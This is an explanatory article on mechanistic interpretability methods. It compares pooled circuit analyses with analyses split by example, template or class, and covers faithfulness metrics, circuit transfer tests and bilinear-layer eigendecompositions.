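1. Run the network on a dataset and record the activations in each chosen layer. Find the directions along which the activations vary most (their principal components), drop those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest so that each has a variance of 1. In the last layer, only centre and rotate the activations.
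2. Work backwards from the last layer. At each earlier layer, compute the Jacobian J(x) for every input x, which gives the derivative of each new feature in the next layer with respect to each direction in the current one.
3. Stack the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall table and find its singular vectors, which are the eigenvectors of M = [J(x₁)ᵀJ(x₁) + … + J(xₙ)ᵀJ(xₙ)] / n. Use them as the new basis, drop directions that have almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by the size of their effect.
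4. Score each pair of features in adjacent layers on every input by multiplying the earlier feature's value by its average derivative as the layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values. Take the RMS of these scores over the dataset to get the strength of the edge.

The example with classes A and B is step 3 applied to a next layer with only one feature. Step 4 uses the RMS because positive and negative scores would cancel in a plain sum.

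In the local interaction basis, "local" refers to adjacent layers, not to nearby inputs. An earlier version, the global interaction basis, takes derivatives of the network's final layer instead of the next one. Both versions are pooled analyses because they combine all inputs before choosing a basis.

Bushnaq and colleagues state in a footnote that the singular vectors for a single input always give the sparsest interactions for that input. In that basis, the Jacobian has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so each feature influences at most one feature in the next layer. They describe the basis from the stacked table as a guess at the best choice for the whole dataset and have not proved that it always gives the sparsest interactions.

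How much this compromise loses depends on how much the Jacobian varies between inputs. In the theoretical paper behind the method, Bushnaq and colleagues show that a closely related basis makes the interactions one-to-one when the step between two layers is linear. The Jacobian is then the same for every input, so pooling loses nothing.

That paper also assumes that activations and derivatives can be averaged separately, which is doubtful when classes use different parts of a network. Suppose unit j has an activation of 1 on photographs of animals and 0 on photographs of vehicles, while the derivative of the output with respect to the input of a later unit i is 0 on animals and 1 on vehicles. The effect of a small change in the weight from j to i is the activation times the derivative, which is 0 on every photograph. But if half of the photographs show animals, the average squared activation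 and the average squared derivative are both 0.5. Their product is 0.25, which makes an irrelevant weight look important.

### Results on images and text

The Local Interaction Basis worked fairly well on small image classifiers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The networks classified 47–48% of test photographs correctly, which is typical for such a simple design. The researchers removed the weakest edges until accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. In every layer of every network, the new basis needed fewer edges than the principal components. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough.

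They also found a single direction in each layer that captures most of the separation between animals and vehicles. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random photograph from one group scores higher than a random photograph from the other. The direction in the last layer reached 0.932, close to the full network's 0.946. The principal components spread the same distinction over several directions. Pooling helped here because the contrast between animals and vehicles only appears when the data contain both.

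The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. To check their interpretation, Bushnaq and colleagues set each photograph's value along the direction to the average for its true group, and overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The rise is good evidence that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles, because the new values carried the correct answer to that question. The test doesn't show what the remaining 46% of the variance represents. They suggest either noise or a second function, which could matter only for some classes.

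The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others that the researchers examined had no clear meaning. They could remove 80–95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1 with either the new basis or the principal components, and the new basis was only slightly better. They concluded that even a larger gain would not have made the graph understandable.

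Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the cause was their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Language models may instead represent many more features than dimensions, with few active on any one input. This explanation differs from blending, which can occur in the example above with only two directions in two dimensions. The two problems may well occur together, though, since a network with thousands of rarely used features would have many overlapping directions for a pooled method to blend. The experiments did not test the bases of separate groups of inputs, so they cannot show how much blending contributed.

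Two of the same researchers have since dropped the assumption. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide a network's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They allow more pieces than a layer has dimensions, and search for pieces such that only a few are needed on any one input. In a language model with 67 million parameters, they found that many of the pieces had recognisable roles.

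### Merging

A pooled circuit can also mislead when it contains all the important parts, because it doesn't show which inputs use which parts. In the small ReLU network, for example, a circuit with both units reproduces the output perfectly at (1, 2) and at (1, −2), although each input uses only one unit.

Rai and colleagues tested whether this happens in language models by mixing two tasks. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, with prompts that list which object is in which box and end with words such as "Box D contains the". They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then found a third circuit from 600 prompts split equally between the tasks. Each circuit contained the top-ranked 5% of the model's edges. The table gives their faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task.

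| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, which suggests that the model uses a different mechanism for each. The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, so someone who knew only its scores could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both.

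Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Across all the models, methods, task pairs and mixtures tested, 88–99% of a mixed circuit's edges appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits. Two circuits of this size cover at most 10% of the model's edges, so chance cannot explain the overlap. The mixed circuit is therefore mainly a combination of the other two.

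When scores are averaged over an equal mixture of two tasks, an edge that scores 1.0 on arithmetic and 0 on entity binding scores 0.5, which is still far more than most edges score on any task. The important edges for both tasks therefore stay near the top of the ranking. As one task's share of the data shrinks, the average scores of its important edges fall. Rai and colleagues varied the shares in GPT-2, mixing prompts to be completed with a name, such as "Mary", with repeated sequences to be continued. A circuit found without any name prompts did worse on them than the fully ablated network. With 30% name prompts, the circuit was 88% as faithful as a dedicated circuit, and with 40% it was equally faithful.

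Rai and colleagues also found merging when they measured each edge's effect by ablating it directly, which was practical for only one pair of tasks in GPT-2. Merging did not always occur. With a cruder version of attribution patching, the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding in Llama scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. They therefore claim only that merging can happen without affecting faithfulness.

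The exception also shows that counting shared edges reveals little about what a circuit can do. That circuit shared 73% of its edges with the entity-binding circuit but failed almost completely on entity binding. The more successful mixed circuit matched the arithmetic circuit's performance on arithmetic, though it shared only 43% of its edges with that circuit. Evidently, losing a few edges can disable a mechanism, while many of the edges in a circuit of this size contribute little.

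A dataset for a single task could also mix examples that rely on different mechanisms, and this would be harder to notice than a mixture of sums and questions about boxes. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for one variant of a task often don't work for another, so they propose grouping the examples before averaging their scores.

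## Checking whether a pooled explanation hides differences

Grouping the examples takes extra work and leaves several circuits to interpret instead of one, so it makes sense to check first whether a pooled circuit hides anything. The easiest checks reuse results from the pooled workflow. Transfer tests between variants of a task take the most work, because they need new datasets and a new circuit for each variant.

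### Faithfulness on each example

Researchers usually report one faithfulness score for a whole dataset. Plotting the score for each example shows whether the circuit works about equally well on all of them or fails on a recognisable group.

For example, Rai and colleagues used prompts with two word orders to find a circuit in GPT-2. Some prompts name the recipient first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), and others name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). The circuit scored 0.73 on a mixture of the two, but 0.76 on giver-first prompts and only 0.40 on recipient-first ones.

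The mixed circuit evidently misses something on recipient-first prompts, but this gap alone doesn't show that the two word orders need different mechanisms. Even a circuit found only from recipient-first prompts scored just 0.59 on them, so circuits of this size do worse on these prompts even when made for them. A circuit found only from giver-first prompts scored nearly as high on recipient-first prompts, at 0.55.

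Scores for single prompts need even more care. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores can vary widely between prompts even when the average looks good. They also showed that faithfulness changes substantially with details of the ablation, such as whether researchers ablate whole components or single edges. The seven earlier studies they compared all used different procedures.

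*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces most of the extreme scores to the denominator of the faithfulness formula, which is the gap between the full and the ablated network. Suppose this gap is 0.01 on one prompt and the circuit produces a gap of 0.05. The circuit's faithfulness is 5, although its output differs from the full network's by only 0.04. On another prompt, the full network's gap is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.6. The faithfulness of 0.75 looks much better, but the circuit's output is off by 0.2.

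Wu and colleagues found extreme faithfulness scores even when they searched for a separate circuit for every prompt, so averaging over dissimilar prompts cannot be the main cause. In GPT-2 small, one prompt's circuit was within 0.27 of perfect faithfulness with 31 edges, but a larger circuit for the same prompt missed it by about 80. The worst scores tended to occur on prompts where the full network's behaviour was weak. The raw difference between circuit and network tended to be larger where the behaviour was strong.

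Part of this pattern comes from the network itself. On prompts where the behaviour is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more, while minor edges contribute only slightly more. For example, the important edges might contribute 8 and the minor ones 2 on a strong prompt, but 1 each on a weak prompt. A circuit with only the important edges then captures 80% of the total on the strong prompt and 50% on the weak one, although the same edges matter on both.

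It is therefore best to plot the raw difference next to the faithfulness score. A cluster of poor results is a warning sign if it appears in both plots and matches some property of the prompts. A plot without such a cluster is less informative, because a circuit that merges two mechanisms can score well on every example, as the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding showed.

### Parts that recur across examples

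A researcher who keeps the pooled workflow's scores for each example can extract a small circuit from each one and check how often the same parts recur. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, do this with a measure called Reuse@P. Each example's circuit Cᵢ contains the parts with the highest scores on that example, such as the top 10%. The task circuit S contains every part that appears in at least P% of the example circuits. Then

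Reuse@P = average over all examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|,

which is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit.

The choice of P determines what this measure can detect. Suppose that 60% of the examples use parts a, b, c and d, while the rest use a, b, e and f. At P = 50%, the task circuit is {a, b, c, d}. It covers all of each circuit in the larger group and half of each circuit in the smaller one, so reuse is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is high for a dataset with two distinct groups. At P = 75%, only a and b remain, and reuse falls to 0.5. If the two groups were equally large, all six parts would pass the 50% threshold and reuse would be 1.

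Li and Subramani measured reuse on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the parts were components (attention heads and whole feed-forward layers), median reuse was 88.6% at P = 50%. The average fell to 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% at P = 100%. Either noise or distinct groups of examples could cause this drop. Comparing the example circuits in pairs helps distinguish the two causes, because distinct groups produce high overlap within each group and low overlap between groups, while noise lowers overlap everywhere.

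High reuse of components is weak evidence for a single mechanism, because unrelated tasks use many of the same components. When Li and Subramani ablated a task's own component circuit, accuracy on that task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they ablated another task's circuit.

They also measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.56 between the component circuits of different tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward layers. These layers probably do general work that every task needs. Since addition and name prediction share this many components, two mechanisms within one task can too.

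Circuits made of single neurons showed the reverse pattern. They were specific, since ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's, but median reuse at P = 50% was only 3.9%. Despite this low reuse, the examples could still share a mechanism. In the arithmetic study described earlier, many neurons responded only to a narrow range of results, so two sums could follow the same general strategy and still use different neurons.

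The choice of attribution method also affects how much circuits overlap. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task, the component circuits they found had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. Circuits for different tasks found with a single method had a higher index, 0.56, so only circuits found by the same method are worth comparing.

### Resampling the dataset

A circuit may also depend on which examples happen to be in the dataset. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat each pooled score as an estimate of an average over all possible inputs. They measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt by intervening on the edge, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the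 mean.

To see how this affects circuits, they used the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets from the original with replacement. They searched for a circuit using each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs. The Jaccard index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

A dataset with several mechanisms could produce such instability. The share of a rare group varies from one resample to the next, which can move that group's edges in and out of the circuit. But noise in the scores has the same effect, particularly when circuits are small. Some of the circuits in this study had ten edges or fewer, and two ten-edge circuits that share eight edges have a Jaccard index of only 8/12 = 0.67. Méloux and colleagues add that several circuits may fit the behaviour equally well, so more data would not show which one is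 right.

Wu and colleagues reduced the instability by changing only the scoring method. The usual method moves the input in steps from the counterfactual to the original prompt, averages the derivative over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the derivative at each step by the change in activation during that step and adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 9 in one step and from 9 to 10 in the next, and the derivative is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. The usual score is 0.5 × 10 = 5. CEAP gives 1 × 9 + 0 × 1 = 9, which is the actual change in the output.

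Across separate samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least as much as those found with the usual method, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Since better scoring makes circuits more stable, instability under resampling does not by itself show that a dataset contains several mechanisms.

### Rephrasing the prompts

Rephrasing prompts is a controlled way to change the inputs while keeping what people regard as the same task. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from one task, written in several templates, and found a circuit for each prompt. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

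*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that a single circuit may not be able to explain a task, since people can phrase the task in countless ways. The conference abstract calls finding a single circuit that does so impossible, and the full paper's conclusion suggests the same, but the full paper's abstract says only that it may be challenging. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because results from small models and three simple tasks don't show how many groups of templates there are.

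Rephrasing does not always have this effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines the circuits that language models use to rate text. For one rating task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits before and after rewording the instruction had a Jaccard index of 0.749. Circuits from two halves of the original data had an index of 0.65–0.70, and random circuits stayed below 0.05. Rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than resampling did. Any rephrasing check needs this comparison between halves, because 0.749 alone could easily have looked like evidence of a change.

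*RESCUE* (2026) identifies circuits linked to recurring reasoning errors and ablates the same circuits on reworded problems. It measures the change in accuracy instead of how much circuits overlap between wordings. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and error type, by an average of 15.0 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 46.2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The gains ranged from 8 to 66 points, so a circuit may still matter more for some problems or wordings than for others.

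Another weakness of overlap measures is that an edge just above the cut-off counts fully, while one just below it doesn't count at all. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off by keeping a score for every edge. He compares two subtasks by rank correlation, which measures how similarly they order the edges on a scale from −1 to 1. A model is circuit-stable on a task if, for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers, the expected correlation between two randomly drawn subtasks exceeds a chosen level.

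Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2b, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. Linking subtasks whose correlation was at least 0.6 produced about five families, such as problems in which the first number is longer. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed a single family. Because the result depends on the threshold, a researcher should report results for several. The grouping at 0.6 did match a difference in behaviour, since swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%.

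### Transfer tests between variants

Overlap shows whether two circuits have the same parts, but not whether one can perform the other's function. A transfer test measures this by finding a circuit on one variant of a task and computing its faithfulness on another. Comparing eight variants takes eight circuit searches and 64 faithfulness tests.

Rai and colleagues ran the largest set of such tests described here. They built 32 variants of four tasks: seven for supplying a name, 17 for entity binding, five for addition and three for continuing a repeated sequence. They compared only variants that differed along one of three axes:

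- complexity, such as two people or three
- syntax, such as which object in a list the question is about
- domain, such as real names or labels like "Person X"

For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit with the top 5% of the model's edges and kept 200 other prompts for testing. They did this in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do. This gave 137 pairs of variants. They excluded one pair because the full and ablated networks scored almost equally on one of its variants, which made faithfulness too unstable to use.

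Let f(C, D) be the faithfulness of circuit C on test prompts D. When a circuit moves from variant i to variant j, its shortfall is

f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ).

Both terms use the same test prompts, so the shortfall compares the transferred circuit with the one made for those prompts.

A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. To estimate the floor for a variant, Rai and colleagues drew two resamples of its test prompts and computed how much the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit differed between them. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. For each pair of variants, they used the larger of the two floors. The median floor was 0.056, and the range was 0.013 to 0.219.

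| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Entity binding accounted for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. All nine pairs of repeated-sequence variants transferred in both directions, which shows that changing a prompt doesn't always require a different circuit.

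The failures could be large. Some prompts given to Qwen listed eight objects in boxes and asked about one of them. The circuit made for questions about the eighth object scored 0.93 on those questions, but the circuit made for questions about the first object scored only 0.27 on them. The eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first object, so transfer worked in only one direction. (The paper's main text gives the first-object circuit's score on its own questions as 0.93, but the full results give 0.80.)

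### What one-way transfer means

If a circuit fails on another variant, it lacks something that the other variant needs. This doesn't establish that the network has two mechanisms, because one circuit may contain the other. In Llama, the circuit for prompts with three people scored 0.98 on both three-person and two-person prompts. The two-person circuit scored 0.90 on its own prompts but 0.57 on three-person ones. The longer prompts probably need everything the shorter ones do, plus something more. Rai and colleagues give this as one possible explanation of one-way transfer. The other is that the network has two mechanisms that partly overlap.

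*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for subject–verb agreement. Activations worked better when copied from other sentence templates into one called SIMPLE than when copied in the opposite direction. This too could mean that simple sentences need only part of a larger mechanism.

A poor circuit search can also produce one-way transfer. On test prompts listing three objects, Qwen's three-object circuit scored 0.41, while the circuits for the six other list lengths all scored at least 0.82. The three-object circuit did not transfer to any of the other lengths. These six pairs are among the 86 one-way results, probably because the search missed important edges for lists of three. It is therefore worth checking that each circuit works well on its own variant before interpreting a transfer test.

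The noise floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts, but the circuit also depends on which 600 prompts were used to find it. Circuits found from separate halves of one variant's data had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, so some of the failures could come from the circuit search. A fairer floor would include the transfer between two circuits found from separate samples of the same variant.

As a control, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trains six models on a task with two known mechanisms. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should find the answer earlier in the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Circuits transferred almost perfectly between separate samples of the same condition, with a score of 0.999, but scored −0.056 between the two conditions. The test can therefore detect different mechanisms when they are entirely separate.

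### Pairs that fail in both directions

Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. The table lists all seven pairs. The scores in brackets are for the circuit made for the test prompts.

| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names, letter labels | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
| Llama | Names, letter labels | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
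| Qwen | Names, letter labels | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
| Llama | Three people, extra sentence | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| Llama | First object, eighth object | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |
| Qwen | Third object, eighth object | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Qwen | Fourth object, eighth object | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |

The change from names to letter labels is the most convincing case, because circuits failed to transfer in both directions in all three models. Some of the other failures are small. In the last row, for example, the eighth-object circuit fell short by 0.059 on questions about the fourth object, just above the floor of 0.053. None of the transferred circuits came close to the zero transfer in the experiment with two known mechanisms, so these variants probably share much of their computation and differ in some steps.

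The entity-binding results do not fully match the three retrieval mechanisms described earlier. The earlier study found that the positional mechanism dominated at both the beginning and the end of a list, yet the first-object and eighth-object circuits in Llama failed on each other's prompts. The model may use the same kind of mechanism at both ends but carry it out with different edges. Rai and colleagues also warn that if the model is much less accurate on one variant, a drop can reflect that variant's difficulty instead of a different mechanism.

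### Reconciling the findings

Li and Subramani found high component reuse, and Wu and colleagues found differences between templates. Both findings can be true because the two studies compare different parts of the network. Two prompts can use the same attention heads and feed-forward layers while information takes different routes between them. For example, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that reworded prompts used many of the same components even where the edges between them changed.

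The two variance studies are harder to reconcile. Wu and colleagues write that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, citing Méloux and colleagues. But Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were more similar on average under paraphrasing (Jaccard index 0.799) than under the bootstrap (0.561). One reason for the discrepancy may be that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, the task for which Wu and colleagues describe almost no overlap between groups of templates.

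Another reason may be that Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If a dataset mixes several templates, its pooled circuit can stay much the same after paraphrasing even though each template uses its own edges.

The finding that variation between prompts is mostly harmless is also compatible with the finding about templates. The first finding concerns faithfulness scores, and Wu and colleagues observed extreme scores within single templates, where the circuits were usually very similar. A wide spread of scores within one template is therefore a poor reason to split the data, while a consistent difference between templates is a better one.

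Even then, low overlap doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, since circuits with different edges can perform the same function. In the tests by Rai and colleagues, overlap hardly predicted transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Wu and colleagues do give one example in which a difference between circuits affected behaviour. They took a circuit that should have made the model favour plural verbs and applied it to a different prompt, but the model favoured singular verbs. Transfer tests between their two groups of templates would show how common such failures are.

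## Analysing each class separately

When the inputs have class labels, the simplest way to divide an analysis is by class, because this doesn't require choosing a clustering method or the number of groups. Classifiers also learn from these labels, so they may well process different classes differently.

"Analysing a class" can mean restricting the inputs or explaining one output. A researcher can run the network only on photographs of cats and study everything it does with them, which gives a regional explanation. Explaining one output, such as the score for "cat", on all photographs gives a global explanation of that output. If the network lowers the cat score whenever a photograph contains wheels, an explanation of the cat score on all photographs includes this mechanism, but an analysis of cat photographs would probably miss it, because few of them contain wheels.

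Some studies do both at once. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) search vision transformers for the circuit behind one class of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They use only photographs that the model classifies correctly, and they remove edges that matter little for that class's score. To make the counterfactual input, they cut out the object and fill the hole with plausible background. Both versions share the rest of the background, so this search will tend to drop any mechanism that recognises a class by its surroundings. Accuracy on one class also doesn't measure whether a circuit can tell that class from others, since a circuit that always output "zebra" would score perfectly on photographs of zebras.

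### Explaining one score exactly

In most networks, the Jacobian changes with the input, so no single table describes a class's score everywhere. A bilinear layer is an exception. Instead of applying ReLU to one weighted sum, each of its units computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this to write the score for class c as

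score(x) = xᵀQ_c x.

Q_c is the interaction matrix of the class, and its entries say how much each product of two input features adds to the score. If unit k has the weight vectors uₖ and wₖ and feeds into class c with weight pₖ, then Q_c is the sum of pₖuₖwₖᵀ over all units. Averaging Q_c with its transpose makes it symmetric without changing any score, because x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so

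score(x) = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector is a pattern that raises the score if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if negative. The patterns don't interact, so the score is the sum of their contributions. The formula comes from the weights alone and holds for every input.

Take two classes and two input features:

| Class | Q_c | Score | Pattern that raises it | Pattern that lowers it |
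|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [1, 0; 0, −1] | x₁² − x₂² | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | [0, 1; 1, 0] | 2x₁x₂ | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |

Both classes have clear patterns, but a pooled analysis finds none. The gradient of each score is 2Q_c x. Suppose the two input features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding up the squared-gradient matrices of the two scores and averaging over the inputs, as the Local Interaction Basis does, gives

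M = 4(Q_A² + Q_B²) = 4 · 2I = 8I,

where I is the identity matrix. Every direction is an eigenvector of M with the same eigenvalue, so the analysis has no reason to prefer one direction to another.

Part of this loss comes from squaring, which removes the signs of the eigenvalues, so Q_A² equals I even before pooling. But pooling can also cause this loss by itself. If Q_A were [1, 0; 0, 0] and Q_B were [0, 0; 0, 1], each square would still show its class's single pattern, but the sum would again be I.

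### Results on digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter. The two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly respond to signs of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors respond to edges typical of one garment, such as the gap between trouser legs.

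Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by 0.01%. The patterns were also consistent across training runs: the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on model size.

A task with a known answer provides a stricter test. The network had to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Pearce and colleagues decomposed the "true" score minus the "false" score and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the others close to zero. Its eigenvector measured similarity to the target picture, so the method recovered the rule from the weights without using any images.

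They analysed the difference because a classifier's answer depends only on how its scores compare. Adding the same matrix to every Q_c would change the eigenvectors of every class but leave the predictions unchanged. If A and B in the example above are the only classes, the prediction depends on Q_A − Q_B, whose eigenvectors, (0.92, −0.38) and (0.38, 0.92), are not patterns of either class. With more classes, a researcher can remove the ambiguity by first subtracting the average matrix from each Q_c.

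For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors raised the scores for 5, 6 and 8 by about the same amount. The network still answered correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least. Explaining the answer therefore requires comparing the score for 5 with the scores for the other digits.

Pearce and colleagues also decomposed all ten matrices together to find important combinations of classes. The top combination roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. Like the animal-or-vehicle direction described earlier, it contrasts groups of classes. They found this joint decomposition no easier to interpret than the separate ones, but expect it to become more useful as the number of classes grows.

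Language models have no small set of classes, but the same decomposition works for any output direction. In a small model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues examined an internal feature that promotes positive words when a negation such as "not" occurs in a negative context. The feature's decomposition had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). Class B has the same structure, in which the score is a product and neither factor has an effect alone. The two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, though two eigenvectors also gave a good approximation of most of the features they tested in three models.

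### Deeper and ordinary networks

The exact formula covers a single bilinear layer. With three layers, a class's score can contain products of up to eight input features, and one matrix can't describe it. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial solution for a three-layer network trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The first two layers were almost linear, so the researchers could trace each digit's top eigenvector in the last layer back to the image, where it looked like the digit. They could also remove about 70% of the network's dimensions without losing accuracy. The network's accuracy was 85.4%, against 87.3% for a comparable ReLU network.

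Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, approximate a ReLU network with the quadratic function closest to it. For a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs, measured on artificial inputs drawn from a separate Gaussian distribution for each digit. Despite this high overall figure, the quadratic could still fit a few unusual inputs poorly. For part of training, its eigenvectors for the digit 3 looked like a 3.

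Class-specific matrices can also locate a change in a network. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare two bilinear networks by computing, from their weights alone, how similar their outputs would be on random inputs, either for all outputs together or for one class's score. In one experiment, they planted a backdoor in a digit classifier by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling those images "9". The finished network classified 96% of stamped images as 9 but performed normally on clean ones. The table shows how sharply each measure separates versions of the network saved before the change from those saved after it.

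| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| New measure, all outputs | 0.24 |
| New measure, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Images stamped with the diamond give the clearest signal, but only someone who already knows about the diamond can make them. Explaining the score for 9 over all possible inputs also reveals that something changed. Restricting the inputs to clean 9s would not reveal the backdoor, which acts on images of other digits. The experiment used a one-layer network, and the method works only on networks built from multiplications, which excludes most current models.

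If a task has few enough inputs, researchers can tabulate a class's score on every input, for any network. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) do this for arithmetic modulo 97 in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, recording each possible answer's score for all 97 × 97 pairs of numbers. They also argue that training keeps the separate patterns in a bilinear layer from mixing, but their proof covers only the idealised case in which the layer's patterns line up with those of the ideal solution from early in training.

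### Class means and the variation around them

Restricting the inputs doesn't require a special architecture. The simplest way to describe how a layer responds to a class is to take the average of its activations over that class, called the class mean, and the within-class covariance, which records how individual inputs vary around that mean. If h is the vector of activations for one input, h_c is the mean for class c, and all classes are equally large, then

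average of hhᵀ = average of h_c h_cᵀ + average within-class covariance.

A pooled analysis usually uses the eigenvalues of the left side, which don't show how much comes from each term on the right. Suppose a layer has two units. In one network, the first unit is always 2 for class A and −2 for class B. In another, it is 2 for half the examples in each class and −2 for the other half. In both networks, the second unit varies around zero with variance 1 in every class, independently of the first, so the pooled matrix is [4, 0; 0, 1]. The top direction separates the classes perfectly in the first network but carries no information about them in the second.

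*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) uses this kind of split to explain a pattern researchers kept finding in image classifiers. Most eigenvalues of the pooled matrices form a large cluster, and a few lie far outside it, often one per class.

Papyan divides gradients further by computing the gradient of the loss for each image of class c as if its label were c′. Averaging these gradients over all images of class c gives a cross-class mean, such as the mean gradient for cats labelled as dogs. Ten classes give 100 of these means. This separates the choice of inputs (c) from the choice of label used to judge the output (c′), which people tend to confuse.

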